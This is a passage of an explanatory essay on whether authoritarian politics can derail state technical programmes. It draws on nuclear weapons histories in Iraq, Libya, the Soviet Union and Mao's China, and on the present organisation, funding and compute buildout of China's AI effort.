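# Whether authoritarian politics can stall a state AI programme

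## The question, and how China's AI effort is organised

Authoritarian governments have long run large technical programmes to develop nuclear weapons, missiles, computers, microchips and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some reached their goals and some did not, and scholars disagree about how much the regimes' own politics affected the results. A ruler who can move money and scientists to a project by decree can also jail the scientists, set ministries against each other or insist on a design that does not work. Can such politics stop a programme that the leaders want? The historical evidence comes from the Soviet Union, East Germany, Iraq, Libya and China. The current case is China, where the Communist Party has made AI a national priority and private companies train the leading models.

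In an authoritarian regime, voters cannot remove the leaders through competitive elections, and the leaders face few independent checks. A state programme is a technical effort in which the government mainly sets the goals, supplies the money and picks the leading staff. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a programme can improve every year and still fall further behind the frontier.

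A state programme can have four outcomes. It may succeed, reaching its own goals with resources in proportion to the result. It may succeed wastefully, producing a bomb or a chip but using far more money, talent or lives than the same result required. It may stall, missing its own goals for years while its institutes stay open and funded. Or the government may abandon it. A regime derails a programme when its own political acts cause the government to abandon it or leave it lastingly behind. A few bad years followed by recovery do not count.

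It is hard to tell from outside whether a state programme has stalled or cost too much. Governments have little reason to announce a stall, and officials can hide one by moving the deadline or redefining the goal. Judging whether a programme cost too much requires knowing roughly what the same work would have cost under other management, and often there is no good comparison.

### Three causes that are easy to confuse

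A setback may come from domestic politics, technical difficulty or foreign restrictions. Domestic politics covers acts the regime could have avoided, such as a purge, a feud between ministries or an order to use a particular machine. Technical difficulty would have slowed a democracy too. Foreign restrictions are imposed by other governments, mainly through export controls, which limit the sale or transfer of technology abroad. A rough test for whether domestic politics caused a setback is whether it would have happened under a different government facing the same engineering problem and the same foreign restrictions.

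Technical difficulty and foreign restrictions hamper Chinese AI, apart from any effect of its politics. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* reports that Xi Jinping acknowledged shortcomings in basic theory and key core technologies at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. According to Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, a 2023 Chinese assessment projected that the country's integrated circuits would still trail the world's leaders in 2030.

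In October 2022, Washington restricted sales to China of advanced graphics processors, the chips used to train large models. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged in a history of Chinese AI policy that these controls did modest damage, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Nobody in Beijing could know at the time that the damage would be modest. In December 2024, Washington added controls on chipmaking equipment and memory chips, according to the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

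American and Chinese causes are hardest to separate in the supply of chips. Chip for chip, Chinese AI processors are still years behind Nvidia's, and The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026) attributes this partly to the American-led campaign to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. But Washington has since cleared sales of one powerful Nvidia processor, the H200, and American officials described the number shipped as "trivial", while Beijing was telling its firms to find alternatives. If a Chinese laboratory is short of Nvidia processors in 2026, either government may be responsible. An order from Beijing belongs under domestic politics, even if fear of American controls prompted it, because it is still Beijing's decision.

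Foreign pressure also changes China's domestic planning. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, reads the plan for 2026–2030 as a response to the chip controls. In her reading, if China cannot buy enough processors, it must get more out of those it has. Whether that response succeeds is a separate question from the controls that prompted it.

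### Who does what in Chinese AI

No single body runs Chinese AI. Matt Sheehan describes in detail how the system is organised in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. He warns that outsiders can barely see the turf wars inside the system and that parts of his account are informed speculation. But he is firm that real power lies with the Party, which controls the ministries through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside them.

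The Party directs science policy through the Central Science and Technology Commission, which it set up in 2023. The commission deliberates on national strategy, chooses major research projects and coordinates the national laboratories. It took over from four separate leading groups within the government, and Cheung sees it as a return to the centralised, Party-led arrangements of the Cold War. Its head is Ding Xuexiang, a former chief of staff to Xi who trained as a materials scientist, but Xi has the final say. Much else about the commission is obscure, including most of its membership, though a Beijing city report indicates that it had held three plenary sessions by the start of 2024. Ding was still a vice-premier and Politburo Standing Committee member in October 2026, when he discussed AI with foreign executives, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua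 SEM advisory board members* (2026).

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large development plans. Premier Li Qiang led a study session there in February 2026 and called for a comprehensive push on AI research, industry and use, as China's State Council (2026) reported. Below it, five agencies matter most:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, coordinates AI policy across the government. It also leads the "AI+" initiative of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy, and has a central part in building data centres.
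- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces the binding rules on AI, including registration and testing of models before release. Political content was its first concern, and it has lately taken up cyber attacks and loss of human control as well.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and much of the technical work on standards.
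- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) serves as the office of Ding's commission, advises the leadership on long-term strategy and funds major national projects.
- The Ministry of Commerce deals with China's own export controls.

The NDRC's place in this list is recent and rather odd. It had a limited role in AI until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the leadership, alarmed at the gap with the United States, apparently asked it to coordinate the other ministries. Sheehan notes that the leadership never made this role formal or public, and that it is unclear how the coordination works or how effective it is. One visible sign of the role is that the NDRC signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. The Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as a measure of standing that affects budgets and careers. The order varies by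 policy, and the industry ministry (MIIT) is listed first on the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, ahead of the CAC and NDRC.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also lists China's foreign ministry, police, intelligence service and army among the bodies with a stake in frontier AI. It finds responsibility similarly scattered in Washington, where no single institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models. The number of agencies is therefore weak evidence of a specifically authoritarian problem, and how they behave towards each other would be better evidence.

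Provinces and cities do much of the spending. After 2017 they wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and competed for companies with subsidies. Liaoning, a north-eastern province of heavy industry, has set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. At a technology park outside Beijing, the municipal government gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting.

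The same article cites economists' estimates that state-guided investment funds put more than $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. These funds predate the enthusiasm for AI. The Carnegie Endowment counts an average of 238 new government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. They were spread more widely across the country than private investors, who cluster on the coast. The 2017 plan redirected this existing system of funds towards AI.

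State-owned companies are also part of the effort. In February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, the official who supervises the largest of them, said they should become key providers of computing infrastructure for AI, as reported in China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).

The models come from private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Z.ai make Kimi and GLM. Alibaba alone has set aside 380 billion yuan for computing and AI infrastructure, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). Several of these companies release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released this way in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Chen and Gu's *China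 advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, called it the world's largest open model by parameter count.

China's AI effort meets at most half of the definition of a state programme. The government sets national goals, pays for part of the infrastructure and decides which models may go on sale. It did not found the leading laboratories or appoint their researchers. The historical cases mostly concern programmes that governments owned outright, so their lessons apply only partly to China.

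### The 2017 plan and the computing network

The State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in 2017 and put the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) in charge of carrying it out. According to the reference site Meta-Guide, the plan's main goal was for China to become a global leader in AI by 2030, in three steps with rising targets, the first due in 2020. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment, though much of that money came from foreign and private investors.

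The plan is of limited use for judging whether China's AI effort has stalled. Its final deadline has not arrived, and the leaders of 2017 thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not foresee general-purpose models. A country could meet the plan's goals in those applications and still trail at the frontier, and something close to this happened. Chinese firms dominated the world market in facial recognition when ChatGPT showed, in November 2022, that they had fallen behind in generative AI. The Carnegie Endowment judges that DeepSeek's R1 model brought China back to the frontier in January 2025. Between 2017 and 2025, an observer could have judged the effort a success or a failure depending on the date they chose.

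Building compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models, is the part of Chinese AI that most resembles a classic state programme. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a project to put data centres in inland provinces with cheap land and electricity. The current version is a national computing network, meant to link scattered data centres so that users anywhere can use them. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a top-level decision in April 2026 that made the network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and the power grid.

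In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the state was considering spending about two trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the plan was still under early discussion. State telecoms firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and government bonds and state investment funds would cover most of the cost. The target is to join the sites into one network by 2028. Spending by Alibaba, Tencent and other private firms is additional.

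Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the figure in the headlines to January 2025, when officials presenting guidelines on data infrastructure projected investment of around two trillion yuan over five years. Trivium China also thought the sum small. It works out at roughly $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were set to invest $760 billion in 2026. Chinese data centres cost less to build, which narrows the gap somewhat but comes nowhere near closing it.

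Larger official figures measure other things. The NDRC expects four trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, but its spokesperson said that computing development relies mainly on investment by enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). MIIT's September 2026 plan gives a figure of 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure as a whole, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). The three sums probably overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake.

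MIIT's plan also sets a physical target of 9,800 EFLOPS of computing capacity for AI by 2030, where one EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second. China had 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, and 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports 2,592 by the end of September. At that pace the target looks reachable, but capacity is a poor guide to useful work. Liu Yunjie, a leading Chinese network scientist, argued in a Party journal in October 2026 that building more centres may not be enough while advanced chips are scarce and existing machines are badly distributed. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, which presents his article, reports that Xi visited one of the inland hubs on the day Liu's article appeared, praised its growth and warned against disorderly expansion.

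The Party's Central Committee and the State Council had already issued joint guidelines for the network a week earlier. In November, MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC followed with a roadmap to 2030 that includes clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026).

### Three views

Observers of this arrangement and the history behind it reach three different conclusions. The first is that authoritarian rule undermines its own technical programmes, because rulers who fear rivals and punish bad news damage the expertise they depend on. The second is that concentrated power lets leaders complete the programmes they value most. Xi put this view to China's scientists in 2016, when he called the ability to "concentrate our efforts on doing big things" the country's greatest advantage. The third is that China's AI fits neither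 pattern, because companies compete to build the models on foundations that the state provides. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls this "managed pluralism", and *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) also describes the arrangement as less top-down than it is usually portrayed.

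## The case that authoritarian rule undermines its own programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes are a good test of the claim that authoritarian rulers damage their own projects, because they all have the same goal and a first explosion usually shows outsiders when one has succeeded. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) used this record to develop a detailed version of the argument in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. He starts with the fact that later countries took longer to build the bomb than earlier ones, and most of them failed, even though nuclear knowledge and equipment had spread around the world since the 1940s.

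Hymans counts 17 countries that made a dedicated effort to build nuclear weapons. He leaves out countries that only explored the idea, such as Sweden and Switzerland. All seven projects that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started in 1970 or later, only those of South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed, and Iran's project was still open when he wrote.

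The 17-year average is shaky because it comes from only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. The fall in the success rate is better supported, though Hymans admits that every list of this kind is unreliable because governments hide their nuclear history. He also changed the list he borrowed from the scholars Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, removing Argentina, which he thinks never had a weapons project, and adding Yugoslavia and Syria. Those changes make little difference, since without them the count is five failures in nine later projects instead of six in ten.

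### Why interference slows scientists down

A bomb project depends on large numbers of scientists and technicians doing meticulous work for years. Hymans, replying to reviews of his book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), says that good management of such people requires giving them ample resources, letting them control how they work and winning their commitment to the project, most likely by appealing to national pride.

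When a ruler relies on greed and fear to motivate a programme's staff, they stop thinking of themselves as professionals, avoid drawing attention to themselves and blame each other for delays. Hymans (2012) concludes in *Botching the Bomb* that the harder politicians have pushed for a nuclear bomb, the less productive their programmes have become.

A sensible ruler could avoid this mistake, but Hymans argues that many make it because of the kind of state they run. In a neo-patrimonial state, the ruler governs through personal loyalty instead of rules and professional offices, and little stops him or his relatives from interfering in technical decisions. Hymans places the "Weberian legal-rational" state, named after the sociologist Max Weber, at the other end of the scale. In that kind of state, established institutions restrain the leader.

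Dictatorship alone is therefore not the problem. Hymans thinks the Soviet Union was good at "big science" because its bureaucracy was a variation on the western European kind, and he cites the historian David Holloway's finding that Soviet physicists kept their autonomy inside Stalin's bomb project. Mao's China, which tested a bomb in 1964, is harder for the theory to explain.

He finds other explanations for the slowdown weaker. Money cannot be decisive, because famine-stricken China built a bomb and oil-rich Iraq and Libya did not. Technical inexperience does not explain it either, since most of the later countries had already run a research reactor for years when they began, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started in a field that barely existed. Success also does not require steady commitment from political leaders. France tested a bomb in 1960 even though several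 prime ministers had tried to undo their predecessor's 1954 decision to build one.

International controls are a stronger rival explanation for the slowdown, and Hymans accepts that they contributed. But he argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, when Western governments began to enforce longer lists of restricted exports and inspectors began to investigate sites rather than just tour them. The slowdown had started at least 20 years earlier.

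### Iraq: promises, deadlines and a war

In the years before 1981, Saddam Hussein damaged Iraq's nuclear research by sacking and jailing officials and scientists. When Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's top nuclear scientist, objected to the jailing of a colleague, the regime detained him too. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the half-built Osiraq reactor. According to Hymans, the attack backfired. Saddam released Jafar from house arrest, put him back in charge and committed himself to building a bomb. The bombing also stirred the scientists' national pride, and for a while the work went well.

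To make a bomb from uranium, Iraq had to enrich it, which means raising the share of the rarer and lighter uranium-235. Jafar's team chose electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve more sharply, so a collector can catch them separately.

The United States had used this method in the Second World War, with machines called calutrons. Gaurav Kampani, one of the reviewers, blames Jafar for preferring a design based on the Penning ionisation gauge to the proven calutron. Jafar also stopped his teams from sharing information with each other. Saddam left the scientists largely alone in these years, but they still made little progress.

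Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), which draws on archival research and fieldwork for her book *Unclear Physics*, reports that in 1985 the leading scientists in Iraq's nuclear programme promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they could see that they would miss the date. There was plenty of shouting, and they reorganised the programme, but nobody was willing to tell Saddam. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the weapons programme.

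*You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013) dates Kamel's takeover to May 1987. Kamel abruptly dropped electromagnetic separation in favour of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. He also set scientists against each other and made them repeat work that colleagues had finished.

That year Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but he was afraid of Kamel and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run, as Hymans recounts.

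Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Two weeks later Kamel launched a crash programme to make a bomb from enriched reactor fuel that Iraq had bought legally in the late 1970s. In the autumn he falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons. By the time the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and $1 billion and had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Hymans quotes Robert Kelley, a former international inspector, who called the programme a "spectacular failure".

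Whether the programme would have kept failing is disputed. After the war, inspectors were shocked to find large, well-equipped secret facilities. Hymans sees the equipment as proof of how bad the management was. He thinks a motivated team with such machines could probably have built a bomb within a couple of years, but Kamel's scientists were exhausted, cynical and divided, and the programme had "already crumbled from within".

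Braut-Hegghammer, by contrast, finds that the programme was beginning to make progress after its reorganisation, helped by equipment that Kamel bought in Germany and elsewhere in defiance of Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help. She concludes that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about what was wrong with the programme. Hymans stresses interference, and Kamel is his prime example. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, scientists ran the Iraqi and Libyan programmes without interference from the ruler most of the time. Even Kamel, whom she calls notoriously brutal, never carried out his threat to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays.

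More fundamentally, she argues that Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi had weakened their state institutions to keep power in their own hands, and that a weak state cannot plan, carry out and review a complicated technical project. Saddam's bloated bureaucracy was full of competing agencies, and his scientists spent days in meetings blaming each other.

We can't know whether Iraq would have built a bomb if its programme had continued through the 1990s. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that the programme stalled for much of the 1980s, partly because of how the regime governed. The stronger claim, that misrule would have kept Iraq from ever getting a bomb, depends on Hymans's reading of the scientists' morale in 1991. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the programme was late but recovering when war ended it. In that case, Saddam lost the bomb through his foreign policy blunder in starting the war rather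 than through his treatment of his scientists.

### Libya: three decades without a result

Libya began its effort in 1970 and abandoned it in 2003, the longest failure on Hymans's list. In a review of *Unclear Physics*, Helene Lie Asmussen notes that both the Libyan and Iraqi programmes were well funded and received assistance from abroad, including from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Braut-Hegghammer finds that almost nothing worked, not even the telephones and photocopiers. Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in his Cultural Revolution of the 1970s. Libya had few scientists and could not train enough new ones, so it hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian. Some of the Egyptians went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt and apparently won better conditions.

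Libyan scientists often failed to come to work, and the regime could not simply dismiss them, partly because it had no replacements. The scientists spent the 1980s trying to produce centrifuges, without results. At the Soviet-supplied research reactor, nobody could filter the cooling water properly, and sand clogged the pipes.

Libya later bought everything on offer from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology on the black market. According to a 2005 American government report quoted by Hymans, the Libyans could not "put them together and make them work". Inspectors who arrived after Gaddafi gave up the programme found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Braut-Hegghammer writes that staff left equipment unopened partly because they feared Libya's unstable voltage would break it.

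Libya is weak evidence that bullying ruins science, since the regime had trouble even getting its scientists to turn up. It is better evidence that a ruler who wrecks his own administration cannot make up for the damage with money. Even that is uncertain, because Libya had so few scientists that its programme might have failed under any government, and better management would not have fixed the shortage of physicists.

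China has far stronger institutions and far more engineers than Iraq or Libya had, so the weakness of those states is a poor guide to China's AI effort. But a secure and well-organised regime can still prefer loyal officials to able ones, and its officials can still hide bad news, as happened in Iraq and Libya.

### Loyalty and competence

A dictator can have good reason to appoint less competent people. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models the choice as a game between a ruler and his chief subordinate, or vizier. A competent vizier is more dangerous because he is better at telling potential plotters apart and judging which plot is worth joining. Weak and vulnerable rulers in particular therefore hire mediocre but loyal men.

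Incentives do not solve the problem, because a dictator can carry out a threat to punish treason only if the treason fails.

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a ruler needs someone to run a weapons programme. An expert would succeed with probability 0.8 and betray him with probability 0.10. A loyalist would succeed with probability 0.5 and betray him with probability 0.01. Success is worth V to the ruler, and staying in power is worth L. The expert is the better choice only if

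0.8V − 0.10L > 0.5V − 0.01L, which means that L must be below about 3.3V.

A ruler who values power more than about 3.3 times as much as the programme picks the loyalist, which lowers the chance of success from 80 to 50 per cent. By his own standards, this is not a mistake. If he expects prison or death after losing office, he may value power many times more than the programme.

The threshold is higher when he is more secure. If the expert would betray him with a probability of only 0.04, he can choose the expert as long as L is below 10V. A larger programme lowers the threshold. Suppose this one needs three managers, all of whom must succeed and any of whom could bring him down. If their successes and betrayals are independent, three experts are a better choice than three loyalists only when L is below about 1.6V.

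The example is simpler than the published model, which works out the subordinate's loyalty instead of assuming it. Even the published model is not a forecasting tool. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called it a "toy model", a type often impractical for precise estimates. Later researchers have varied the set-up. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. Such models explain why a ruler might sacrifice talent, but only case histories can show how often this happens.

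Saddam's appointments fit the trade-off fairly well. After the Osiraq raid he wanted a bomb more (a higher V), and he brought back an expert who had defied him. Six years later he handed the programme to a relative by marriage. A manager who controls money, factories and officials is better placed to overthrow a ruler than a physicist under guard, so the trade-off should affect the choice of senior managers more than the choice of researchers.

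Hymans finds a similar attitude in Iran, citing a study of personnel practices there by Pari Namazie and Monir Tayeb. They describe a belief that it is much easier to teach skills to a loyal person than loyalty to a skilled one. In China, the Party picks the ministers but not the AI companies' researchers, so favouring loyalty over skill can weaken policy and funding more directly than it can weaken the laboratories.

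### Why subordinates hide bad news

An engineer in Obeidi's position who knows that his machine is a year behind may lose his job or his freedom at once if he reports the delay. If he keeps quiet, he may catch up, or another team may fall behind first and take the blame, so silence can be safer for him even when it is disastrous for the programme.

The errors grow as reports pass up the hierarchy. Obeidi halved his honest estimate when he spoke to Kamel. If officials at three successive levels did the same, the ruler would hear that a machine two years away would be ready in three months. He might then set deadlines to match, which would give everyone below him more reason to lie. Once his staff report success whatever the facts are, he can no longer use a good report to judge whether the programme is working.

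Rulers often know that their staff are misleading them. Braut-Hegghammer writes that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi understood nuclear science, but both came to realise that their scientists passed on only selected information. They looked for ways to get around the problem, with mixed results.

According to Kampani, judging experts is at least as hard for a leader as motivating them. Institutions with routine outside review can do the judging for him, but a clandestine weapons programme keeps outside reviewers out. Secrecy would cause the same problem in a democracy, but personal rule makes it worse because the ruler has usually weakened any office that could contradict his favourites.

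Publicity can correct a ruler's misplaced trust in a scientist. Juan Perón, Argentina's president, put Ronald Richter in charge of his nuclear programme. Hymans describes Richter, an Austrian physicist, as part con man and part madman. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and he understood his mistake only when the rest of the world laughed at the claim.

Chinese companies that publish their AI models face a milder version of this check, because foreign users can test the models. It is harder for outsiders to tell how much useful work a state-funded data centre does, so officials have more room to exaggerate it.

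### What the reviewers dispute

The reviewers praised Hymans's book, and Hymans took them to accept that bad management was a key cause of the slowdown. They were less sure how much of the slowdown it explains. Hymans studied only four countries in depth (Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina) and covered others more briefly. Matthew Fuhrmann complained that the main case studies barely test rival explanations, so readers cannot tell how much management mattered relative to other causes. He doubted, for instance, that one could explain the speed of the American project without the war that drove it.

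Kampani raises the sharpest objection on Iraq. If Saddam left the scientists alone until 1987, Kamel's later bullying cannot explain why they had achieved so little by then. Kampani points instead to Jafar's decisions, a shortage of skilled people and weak industry. He also asks why the same regime succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. Regime type alone does not easily explain that contrast. Part of the answer may be that enriching uranium was harder for Iraqi industry, which gave bad management more chances to do damage.

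The states are also hard to sort into groups. Fuhrmann uses an index of government capacity from the book to list ten of the 17 countries as having neo-patrimonial tendencies. Four of the ten got the bomb (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea), five failed, and Iran's outcome was undecided. Six of the other seven succeeded.

This seems to support Hymans well, although democratic India scores roughly the same as Yugoslavia on the index, and Hymans regards India as a rare developing country with strong legal-rational institutions. Moving India to the other group would make the record three successes out of nine for the neo-patrimonial cases and seven out of eight for the rest. Fuhrmann also calls Stalin's Soviet Union, which is not among his ten cases, neo-patrimonial, and it built its bomb faster than any country except the United States.

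Hymans replies that states lie on a spectrum and can move along it, so a scholar has to examine each one closely. He calls the index "very crude" and puts little weight on it. The reply is reasonable, but a scholar who places a state on the spectrum after studying how its programme went can make almost any outcome fit. Hymans himself wants measures of institutional quality that other researchers could apply and compare across countries.

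Foreign pressure is the hardest factor to separate from bad management. The later projects were mostly in developing countries with weaker institutions, and they also faced increasingly tight controls, so comparing the periods before and after 1970 mixes the effects of both. Foreign force also hit two of the six failed projects. The Gulf War stopped Iraq's, and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. Excluding those two, four of the eight remaining later projects still failed, compared with none of the seven earlier ones.

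Comparing the later projects with each other is more useful, because they all began after the treaty came into force. South Africa, which scores higher than the United States on the capacity index, took five years, while North Korea took 29. This supports Hymans's argument, though two countries are too few to be conclusive.

Foreign pressure does not always slow a programme either. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that Israel's 1981 raid made Saddam more determined to get a bomb. But sanctions and export controls can make parts scarce and push a regime towards unreliable suppliers. A scholar who looks only at the finished record may then blame the managers for the resulting delay.

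Kampani concludes that neo-patrimonial rule is a "necessary but insufficient condition" for failure, and Hymans accepts this as a fair summary of his argument. "Necessary" is too strong, since South Korea also failed and is not among Fuhrmann's ten. "Insufficient" matters more for the general argument, because Hymans grants that exceptional people or circumstances can cancel out the effects of bad institutions. A ruler with every bad habit Hymans describes may still get a bomb if a capable manager keeps him away from the scientists.

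## The case that concentrated power gets priority programmes done

Hymans grants that a capable manager can rescue a weapons programme from bad institutions. People who think concentrated power gets programmes done argue that the ruler often arranges the rescue himself, because he wants the result. A leader who answers to no parliament can give one project first claim on steel, electricity and graduates. He can keep funding it through a famine and order his police and propagandists to leave its staff alone. A protected programme is one that top leaders shield in this way.

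The claim is only that authoritarian governments usually finish the few things their leaders care about most, whatever happens to everything else. This can be true even if they are inefficient and treat scientists badly. The best evidence is the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao, which both built nuclear weapons while their leaders' politics were doing enormous damage elsewhere.

### The Soviet bomb

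Soviet physicists under Igor Kurchatov had been working on an atomic bomb on a small scale since 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a Special Committee in charge of the project and made Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, its chairman. A new agency, the First Chief Directorate, built the mines, reactors and processing plants. The head of the state planning agency sat on Beria's committee, so the project could take materials from almost any other user. It could also take labour from the prison camps, which the secret police ran, and prisoners built much of the secret complex.

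The Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people in the war, and it suffered a famine in 1946 and 1947. Stalin still told Kurchatov in January 1946 not to look for cheap methods, and he promised the scientists a comfortable life, with cars and country houses.

They also worked under threat. Pyotr Kapitsa, the most famous physicist on the committee, wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score. Stalin let Kapitsa leave the project. Kapitsa lost his institute the following year but stayed out of prison. Hymans blames this kind of fear for Iraq's failure. The difference seems to be that Beria mostly left technical decisions to Kurchatov and his colleagues, whereas Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, made them himself.

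Beria had another advantage over Saddam because he could check what his own scientists told him against intelligence reports, which made him less dependent on their honesty. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet physicists had their own design that promised to be lighter and more powerful, but they copied the American bomb for the first test because they knew it worked. They tested their own design in 1951, and it gave nearly twice the yield.

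The clearest case of protection came in early 1949. Party ideologists had taken control of Soviet biology the year before, and they were preparing a conference to condemn "idealism" in physics, by which they meant much of relativity and quantum mechanics. The authorities cancelled it in March, shortly before it was due to open, and physics escaped what had happened to biology. According to a well-known story, Kurchatov warned Beria that if the country gave up those theories it would have to give up the bomb, and Stalin said to leave the physicists in peace because he could always shoot them later. The story is second-hand, and historians disagree about how much the bomb had to do with the decision.

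The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953, almost four years too late. The CIA repeated those dates in a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the explosion. The error is a reason not to infer from a regime's general disorder that its best-protected project must be in trouble too.

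### China's bombs and its satellite

Mao decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955. The Soviet Union helped at first with training, designs and industrial equipment, but in June 1959 it refused to hand over a sample bomb it had promised, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts. By then China was in the middle of a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise quickly.

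China's leaders argued in 1961 about whether to give up. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran defence science, wanted to continue, and Mao backed him. Nie begged meat, fish and soybeans from the navy and the regional army commands to feed his scientists. He also sponsored rules for research institutes that reserved at least five-sixths of working time for professional work, which limited the time for political meetings.

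The bomb programme also needed coordination, because its uranium, special steels, chemicals, instruments and explosives had to come from dozens of ministries and provinces, each with its own plan to fulfil. In November 1962 the Party created a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai, with seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. If a factory was late with a part, somebody on the commission had the authority to make it deliver. China tested a fission bomb on 16 October 1964, less than two years after the commission was created.

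China exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, just 32 months after its first atomic bomb test. The United States had needed more than seven years for the same step. China's first satellite went into orbit on 24 April 1970.

The last two successes came during the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966 against his own party and much of the educated population. Rival factions fought inside the defence ministries, and some scientists died. Zhou put the nuclear and missile ministries under military control in 1967, tried to keep Red Guards out of the key sites, and later had officials list specialists for the army to protect. These measures gave only partial protection, but the work continued.

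### Hymans's explanation and its critics

This record is awkward for Hymans, who classes Mao's China as broadly neo-patrimonial. He says he chose to study China in depth for this reason. He gives two explanations in his reply to the reviewers in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues.

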